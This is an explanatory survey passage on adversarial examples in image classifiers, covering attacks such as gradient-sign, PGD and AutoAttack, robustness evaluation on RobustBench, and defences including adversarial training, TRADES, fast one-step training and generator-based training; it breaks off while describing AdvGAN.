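# Reducing adversarial vulnerability and error in image classifiers with larger networks, more data and adversarial training examples

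## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or ship. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled photographs, and the good ones rarely make mistakes on ordinary test pictures. But someone who knows a network's internals can usually make it misclassify almost any picture by changing the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still classifies such altered pictures correctly.

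Researchers have tried to make classifiers more robust by training them on adversarial examples, using generator networks to produce hard examples, widening the classifiers, and adding real or synthetic training images. On CIFAR-10, a commonly used small test set, the best accuracy under attack has risen from zero to about 74%, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench. The same classifier gets about 94% of unaltered images right. The 74% figure depends on the attack used to measure it, and weak attacks have produced many inflated scores that later fell sharply.

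### What a classifier computes, and what the attacker may do

An image classifier network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, scaled here to between 0 and 1. The network turns them into one score per class, known as a logit. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

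Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and clean error is the remainder. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack.

Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many pictures. ImageNet, in its common form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

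Robust accuracy means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. The most common limit is on the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker with a perturbation budget ε may change every value in the image, each by at most ε. The usual budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by at most eight levels.

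A white-box attacker knows the network's full design and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the output. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) assume a white-box attacker and budgets small enough that the picture's true class stays the same. They concede that robustness to small ℓ∞ changes is necessary but not sufficient, since a real adversary could also rotate a picture, recolour it or stick a patch on it.

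### The first findings

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a picture x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l. Computing it exactly is hard, so they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while holding all pixel values between 0 and 1, and tuned the constant c until the answer changed to l. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, for all the networks they studied. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, answered "ostrich" to a set of randomly chosen pictures after changes that are hard to see. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

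Random noise lowers accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

They also found that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and computed adversarial examples against the first. At their original size, these examples caused 5.9% error on the second network. After amplification to a standard deviation of 0.1, they caused 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. An attacker without access to a network can therefore train a substitute and compute adversarial examples against it, which may also fool the target.

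*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to show why such small changes matter. The classifier's score is the sum of each pixel value times a weight. If an attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, each change raises the score. Together, the changes raise it by ε · m · n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight.

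For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Suppose a two-class classifier of this kind labels a picture "cat" whenever its score is above zero, and one picture scores 0.9, a probability of 71%. The attacker can push that score below zero without changing any pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, adding or subtracting ε at random typically shifts the score by about 0.017. The attacker's advantage also grows with resolution. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with weights of the same size, even the smaller ImageNet budget would allow a shift of about 24.

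Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict that explanation. The arithmetic still shows how tiny changes can add up, and it led directly to a practical attack.

### From one step to many

In a deep network no single list of weights reveals which way to push each pixel. The gradient of the loss does this job: for every pixel value it gives the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, can also compute this one, in a single pass. The gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the direction and spends the whole budget at once:

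x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct class and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixel values. In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a step of ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, the attack made a maxout network, a strong design of the period, misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

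One large step is crude, because the gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker measured it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and measures the gradient afresh at each:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The step size is η, and the projection P returns the picture to the budget after each step. For ℓ∞, P clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack can start at the original picture or at a random point within the budget. PGD became the standard white-box attack, and researchers also use it to make training examples for networks trained to resist attacks.

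Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness scores to two weaknesses of PGD, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. The choice of step size strongly affects the result, and the loss tends to level off after a few iterations even if the attacker runs many more. With cross-entropy, when a network assigns its answer a probability very close to one, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its answers.

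Croce and Hein show that a single attack can overestimate a network's robustness. They tested a network from the 2019 paper *Controlling Neural Level Sets* that has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved version of PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while other attacks lowered it to about 40%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence:

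- APGD with cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD with the "difference of logits ratio" uses the same search with another loss: the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct one, divided by a spread among the network's top scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The attack aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
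- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. An attack succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack is black-box. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and uses up to 5,000 queries per picture without any gradient.

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks, and a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that had no random component. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight of those. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

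RobustBench applies it to submitted classifiers under common rules. A classifier must have gradients that are not generally zero, give its answer without randomness, and not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture. Croce and colleagues exclude designs that break these rules because such designs mostly make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Each entry needs a public paper and, except for temporary "unverified" listings, a copy of the trained network so that the maintainers can run the test themselves. The leaderboard marks classifiers trained on extra data. If anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the lower score appears in a separate column for the best-known robust accuracy.

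After standard training, a WideResNet-28-10 (a convolutional network with 28 layers that are ten times as wide as in the base design) classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy falls to 0.0%.

Every score obtained by attacking a network is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures for which no permitted change fools the network. Computing true robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, usually a loose one. In a few cases the two bounds are close. For example, RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and the high-scoring networks on the list have been evaluated only with attacks.

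### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack shows that the classifier can be fooled on that image. If an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed it. Gradient-based attacks are especially prone to such misses, because anything that makes the gradient less informative hinders the search and can do so without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

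*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how defences obfuscate gradients and how an attacker can get round this. Some defences process the picture with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs that step normally in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the step barely changes the picture, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. Other defences add randomness, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker then averages the gradient over many draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation. Defences that run a long internal loop can make gradients vanish or explode, which a change of variables can fix.

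"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, reducing accuracy to 0% for four of them.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. One-step attacks may beat iterated ones, black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that gradient search missed. It is also a warning sign if a larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, or if an unlimited one does not raise it to 100%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so passing it does not show that a defence is robust, although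 others had come to treat it as a sufficient test. Attacks that inventors design against their own defences are not enough either. Croce and colleagues recount that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues used new tailored attacks to break many defences whose inventors had tried this.

AutoAttack has the same limitation. One entry on RobustBench, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture can alter which values survive, so the gradient is a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. The defence's paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best gradient-based attack lowered accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. This gap is one of the warning signs above. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of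 one lowered the score to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

In other entries a new component sits on top of a network that was already robust. Stable Neural ODE adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. MeanSparse removes small variations of the network's internal features around their average values. The leaderboard also lists the underlying networks, which allows a direct comparison:

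| Defence | Underlying network alone | With the defence, AutoAttack | With the defence, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In each row, the defence appears to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under the tailored attack. The tailored attack on Stable Neural ODE simply computed adversarial examples against the underlying network and transferred them. The one on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA. All three defended networks end up scoring slightly below the networks they were meant to improve. The comparison is not quite even, because the underlying networks have not faced an equally specific attack, but it provides no evidence that the added components help.

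A larger collapse came in 2024 with a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It stacks noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule named CrossMax, which keeps any one layer from dominating. It seemed promising because it had high clean accuracy, needed no adversarial training, and, like many robust networks, produced visibly cat-like features when changes to the picture were optimised towards "cat".

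Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with its inventors' code and measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They first tested the original evaluation on a version of the network built so that every picture certainly had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then assembled a stronger attack from existing techniques:

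- PGD with 500 steps reduced robust accuracy to 54.0%.
- Computing the examples on a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then transferring them, reduced it to 32.6%.
- Averaging gradients over the defence's randomness gave 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss gave 11.3%.

Adding a second attack based on APGD gave a final robust accuracy of 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. These results come from 100 test images, so each is uncertain by a few percentage points, much less than a drop of 51 points.

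Attacks can have errors too. In an earlier version of the same evaluation, a bug let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

They also observe that attacks have broken every empirical defence, meaning one without a mathematical guarantee, except those based on adversarial training. The best-known example is the network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack later reduced that to 44.04%, which RobustBench still lists as the best-known figure for this network.

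## Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples and recomputing them as the weights change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that most later work uses. The researchers first defined what a robust network should achieve, then worked out how to train for it.

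### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over w of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here w stands for the weights, xᵢ for one of the n training pictures, yᵢ for its correct class, and δᵢ for a change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. The attacker chooses each δᵢ to solve the inner maximisation, and the trainer chooses w to solve the outer minimisation.

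Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat. The cross-entropy loss is then about 0.11, so ordinary training has little left to correct. If the worst permitted change to the picture lowers that probability to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61, and adversarial training tries to reduce this higher loss. If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every training picture, no permitted change could fool the network on any of them, but this would not guarantee the same for test pictures.

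Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. A search that climbs the loss may stop at a local maximum and miss a much worse change elsewhere in the budget. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different changes, about as far apart as random points would be, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to resist PGD would also resist other gradient-based attacks.

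### One training iteration

Training repeats the same short cycle many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels, often 128 at a time.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every picture in the batch. Mądry and colleagues started each picture at a random point within a budget of 8/255 and ran seven PGD steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss of the attacked pictures against their original labels. An attacked cat still counts as a cat.
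4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, take one small step that lowers it, and throw the attacked pictures away.

The last step updates the weights as if the attacked pictures were ordinary training data, although the pictures depend on those weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that moving the weights against the gradient at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Common networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions because their functions have kinks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

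They ran PGD only once each time an image came up in training. Running it from several starting points would have multiplied the computation, and each image got a new random start the next time it came up anyway.

### Why stored examples do not suffice

An adversarial example exploits a particular set of weights, so it can stop working as training changes them. This is the drawback of attacking the training set once and training on the saved results, which would take much less computation. In a linear classifier, for example, the attacker lowers a pixel value wherever its weight for the correct class is positive. If training later turns that weight negative, the stored change raises the score of the correct class and makes the picture easier to classify. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so with batches of 128 the weights change about 390 times in every epoch, or pass through the training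 set.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when it is computed against a different network's weights. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 50.0% under seven-step PGD computed against its own weights. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples computed against a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on examples computed against a copy with ordinary training. Examples made before adversarial training began would resemble this last group, and a network can learn to classify all of them correctly while remaining vulnerable to new attacks.

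These figures describe attacks on a finished network, so they are indirect evidence about training on stored examples. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a related problem. Earlier researchers had used one fixed set of examples to plot how the adversarial loss changes as the weights move, which severely underestimates the loss because the examples no longer match the weights.

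### The first robust CIFAR-10 network

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network (one with shortcut connections around groups of layers) and made its layers ten times as wide as in the base design, because narrower networks did worse under attack. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A single gradient-sign step lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 56.1%, and twenty steps of PGD, their hardest test, lowered it to 45.8%. They considered this a significant gain but "still far from satisfactory".

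RobustBench lists the network with a clean accuracy of 87.14% and an AutoAttack score of 44.04%, which is about 1.8 points below this original result. The drop is 3.0 points if measured from 47.04%, which Croce and Hein took as the reported figure, but that number matches a later 20-step PGD test by other researchers, who used smaller steps.

Either drop is small compared with the falls of more than 30 points that AutoAttack caused in other defences. PGD had therefore already found nearly all the adversarial examples that a more varied set of attacks could find three years later. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy only to 53.10%, while the best gradient-based attack lowers it to 44.28%. Under gradient masking, Square Attack might have been the stronger of the two. So the rise from zero to about 44% was real, although slightly smaller than the original test indicated.

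### TRADES: a separate price for each kind of error

In Mądry and colleagues' objective, the network trains only on attacked pictures, and nothing in the loss controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a loss with such a control. They split the error under attack into two parts:

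robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to carry them across it. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term, which later papers usually write as:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean picture x, and x′ is any picture within the budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises predictions that change under attack, whether or not they were originally right, so it needs no label.

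PGD, the attack inside the loss, now searches for the picture whose prediction differs most from the prediction on x. At x, both that difference and its gradient are zero, so PGD would have no direction to step in if it started there. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to x before the first step.

The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets the price of inconsistency. At zero, the loss is that of ordinary training. At very high values, the network can do well by giving nearly the same answer to every picture, which is perfectly consistent and useless. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested each version with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, which is just under 8/255. Six of the ten results show the pattern:

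| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3, while going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, with its simple digits, the same sweep barely lowered clean accuracy, which stayed above 99% throughout.

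For their main result, Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with β = 6, which reached 84.92% clean accuracy. Increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but AutoAttack later lowered it to 53.08%. Most of that further drop came from changing the loss used in the attack. In Croce and Hein's test, robust accuracy was 55.28% under the version that uses cross-entropy and 53.10% under the version that uses a different loss and aims at particular wrong classes.

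TRADES is nine points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network on the leaderboard, but its loss probably explains only a small part of the gap. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a rerun of the plain adversarial objective on a WideResNet-34-10, using ten attack steps in training and keeping the best checkpoint for testing. That network scored 52.60% under AutoAttack, half a point below TRADES, with a clean accuracy of 86.07%. Choosing the checkpoint by its test score inflates the result a little, but is very unlikely to have added eight points. Training details that seem minor, such as when to stop, can matter more than the choice of loss.

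### Attacking the weights as well

The same paper adds a second attack to the training cycle, this time on the network. The idea comes from an observation about generalisation. When small changes to the weights sharply raise the adversarial loss, the network tends to do much better on attacked training pictures than on attacked test pictures. Adversarial weight perturbation trains against such changes directly:

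min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with |vₗ| ≤ γ · |wₗ| in every layer l

Here ρ is the adversarial loss from the original objective, v is a change to the weights, and γ limits the size of v relative to the weights of each layer. In the main experiments γ was 0.005. After attacking the images, the program moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch. It computes the training gradient at these shifted weights, then restores the original weights and updates them with that gradient. This adds about 8% to the training time.

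With TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10 and no extra data, the method reached 56.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.1 points more than TRADES alone, and 85.36% clean accuracy. With the plain adversarial objective, the gain was smaller, from 52.60% to 54.04%. Random weight changes, by contrast, left robustness almost unchanged up to γ = 0.3 and reduced it from about 0.6 upwards.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of the benefit of weight perturbation to the suppression of robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. Results in the original paper are consistent with this explanation. On a small residual network under 20-step PGD, weight perturbation raised the final checkpoint's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. In a similar run, it raised the best checkpoint's only from 52.79% to 55.39%. Anyone who already stops training near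 the best checkpoint should expect the smaller gain. Larger weight perturbations lower robust accuracy, which the 2022 paper attributes to the network using so much of its capacity to resist changes to its weights that less remains for resisting changes to the image.

### What it costs

An ordinary training iteration takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds another pair of passes, so an iteration with a ten-step attack takes eleven pairs. The ten attack pairs can each take somewhat less compute than the pair that trains the weights, since they need gradients only for the pixels. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

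Adversarial training slows every iteration, so it also multiplies the training time of a wider network or a larger training set. A run that would take one day without it takes more than a week.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) saves time by computing the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass. It uses the pixel gradient to strengthen the attack and the weight gradient to update the network. With a WideResNet-34-10, it scores 41.47% on RobustBench, 2.6 points below Mądry and colleagues' network. The more common shortcut is to cut the attack to a single step.

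### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Using a single gradient-sign step to generate adversarial examples reduces each training iteration from eleven forward-backward passes to two. Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, but the networks had no robustness to PGD. They had learned to handle only the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces.

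Later researchers named this failure catastrophic overfitting and found that it happens abruptly. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe accuracy under the one-step attack and accuracy under PGD staying close together for a while. Then, often within one epoch, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. Clean accuracy stays intact. Someone who monitors training with only the one-step attack would therefore see accuracy improve sharply as the defence fails.

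This happens because the one-step attack always moves the same distance, so training lowers the loss at the end of the step and may leave it high along the way. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with one-step attacks of different lengths. Accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a smaller step of 2/255. When they reversed the direction of the attack, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. PGD takes many short steps, so it finds the points where the loss is still high.

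Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes the same collapse in two other ways. The first involves "abnormal" adversarial examples, which lower the loss although the attack was meant to raise it. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them, and suppressing them can prevent the collapse. In the second, the network comes to rely on shortcuts that look robust under the training attack, and adaptively changing the weights during training can break up these shortcuts. Both descriptions are compatible with the geometric account, since a loss surface that bends back down before the end of the jump would produce abnormal examples.

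The best-known early remedy was to start the single step from a random point within the budget. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can prevent the collapse. Their small 18-layer network scores 43.21% on RobustBench, within a percentage point of Mądry and colleagues' much wider one. But in one of Lin's experiments with a magnitude of 16/255, one-step training with random starts still collapsed at the ninth epoch.

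Later remedies were more elaborate. GradAlign penalises the network when its gradients point in different directions within the budget. N-FGSM adds more noise at the start and no longer clips the result. GAT adds a penalty that keeps the network's output smooth around each picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared these methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, alongside two methods that use ten attack steps in training, MART and LAS-AWP:

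| Training method | Attack steps | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1 | 83.69% | 45.96% | 42.80% |
| GradAlign | 1 | 80.45% | 47.63% | 43.92% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.35% | 48.51% | 44.54% |
| GAT | 1 | 81.53% | 52.95% | 47.68% |
| MART | 10 | 82.03% | 53.53% | 47.74% |
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 82.92% | 55.20% | 49.46% |

The best one-step method in the table matches MART and trails LAS-AWP by less than two points, so a one-step attack can give most of the benefit of a ten-step attack with a fraction of the computation. All six results come from the best checkpoint of each run.

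### Two remedies from 2026

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, varies the step length and shortens it when the loss surface starts to bend. To detect bending, the program compares the pixel gradients before and after the step, which agree where the surface doesn't bend. The second gradient takes almost no extra compute, because the weight update already propagates the loss back almost to the pixels. In one run of ordinary one-step training on CIFAR-10, the agreement between the gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and PGD attacks visibly separated.

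SORA turns a similar comparison into a running score v, which is 1 when the surface is perfectly linear. The longest permitted step is α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap, where α₀ is a constant. If v falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the uncapped limit becomes fifty times smaller. SORA then draws a separate random step length for every pixel value, between zero and the limit, so that the network can't adapt to one fixed length. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse with the same settings across datasets and network designs, and that it matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier one-step methods. Fixed settings are practical because a long search for new ones on each dataset would use up much of the time the method was meant to save.

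Zhao and colleagues tested which images make training collapse. They sorted each batch by the network's confidence in the correct class and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger budget on high-confidence images but became prone to collapse when it was used on low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified. When they split the images into 32 groups, halving the budget for the group with the lowest confidence raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. Attacking an image that the network already misclassifies seems to reinforce the mistake.

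Their remedy, Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance, gives each picture its own perturbation budget between 4/255 and 12/255, with larger budgets for pictures the model classifies confidently. For misclassified pictures, it also adjusts the training label to give more weight to the correct class and less to the most likely wrong one. On ResNet-18, the method reached 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.41% for the strongest earlier one-step method that Zhao and colleagues cite. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 60.44% at the best checkpoint and 59.70% at the end of training, so it did not collapse.

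These are PGD scores. AutoAttack lowered them by another three to five points for the one-step methods in the table above, and by nearly six for the ten-step methods.

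## Hard training examples made by generator networks

PGD needs many passes through the classifier for every training batch, and it reuses nothing from one picture to the next. A generator network can instead be trained to produce a perturbation in a single forward pass, and the classifier trains on the perturbed picture. Researchers expected generators to make adversarial training faster and its examples more varied, but the results so far are weak. RobustBench lists one early classifier trained this way, with a robust accuracy of 34.95%, although its small size accounts for an unknown part of that low score.

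### Replacing the search with a network

Ordinary adversarial training searches for a separate perturbation for each picture. With a generator G, a single set of weights θ has to produce all of them:

min over w of max over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + G(xᵢ), yᵢ), with |G(xᵢ)| ≤ ε

As before, w stands for the classifier's weights and L for its loss. To keep within the budget, the generator in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) ends with tanh, a function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying that output by ε gives a valid perturbation. The two networks then take turns:

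1. The generator receives a batch of pictures and produces a perturbation for each.
2. The classifier processes the perturbed pictures with its weights fixed. Backpropagation carries the loss back through the classifier into the generator, whose weights move in the direction that raises the loss.
3. The generator, now fixed, perturbs a batch again, and the classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers its loss against the original labels.

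A generator can't beat an exact search on any picture, because the search could always choose the same perturbation. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series classifiers, gives a theorem in which the gap depends on how poorly the generator approximates the best perturbations and how much optimisation remains unfinished. PGD is also an inexact search, so a well-trained generator could still find examples that PGD misses.

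The generator in an ordinary GAN instead starts from random numbers and produces a whole new picture, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish its pictures from real photographs. The generator learns to imitate the training data, and its loss does not reward making pictures that are hard to classify.

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, introduced an early version of the alternating scheme. (They abbreviate it to GAT, but it is unrelated to the one-step method of that name.) Their generator doesn't receive the picture itself. Its input is Δ, the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the pixels, and it minimises

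P(y | x + G(Δ)) + c · ‖G(Δ)‖²

The first term is the probability that the classifier still gives the correct class after the attack. The second is the squared length of the perturbation multiplied by a constant c. Suppose a perturbation of squared length 0.5 lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.2. At c = 1, the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.7. At c = 2, it would rise to 1.2, so leaving the picture unchanged is better. Lee and colleagues had to tune c because too low a value produced huge perturbations and too high a value produced none. The classifier's loss weighted clean and perturbed pictures equally.

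Lee and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 on hard examples made by a generator network. This raised clean accuracy from 77.48% to 80.33%, compared with 78.12% for training on gradient-sign examples. They also reported better robustness than with training on one-step examples, but they tested it only against one-step attacks, so the evidence for the gain in robustness is much weaker than for the gain in clean accuracy.

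The method didn't save much time compared with ten-step PGD either. Training took three to four times as long as training on one-step examples. If a one-step iteration takes two forward-backward passes, that is equivalent to six to eight passes per iteration, while ten-step PGD takes eleven.

### How strong a trained attack can be

AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a discriminator to make the perturbed pictures look real. Its generator receives the picture and minimises a loss with three parts:

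loss = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and L_GAN is low when the discriminator can't distinguish perturbed pictures from real ones. L_hinge is max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), so it penalizes only the part of a perturbation's length above c. The weights α and β balance the three terms. The discriminator also made the attack more successful on MNIST, where the success rate was 98.3% with all three terms and 91.1% without L_GAN.

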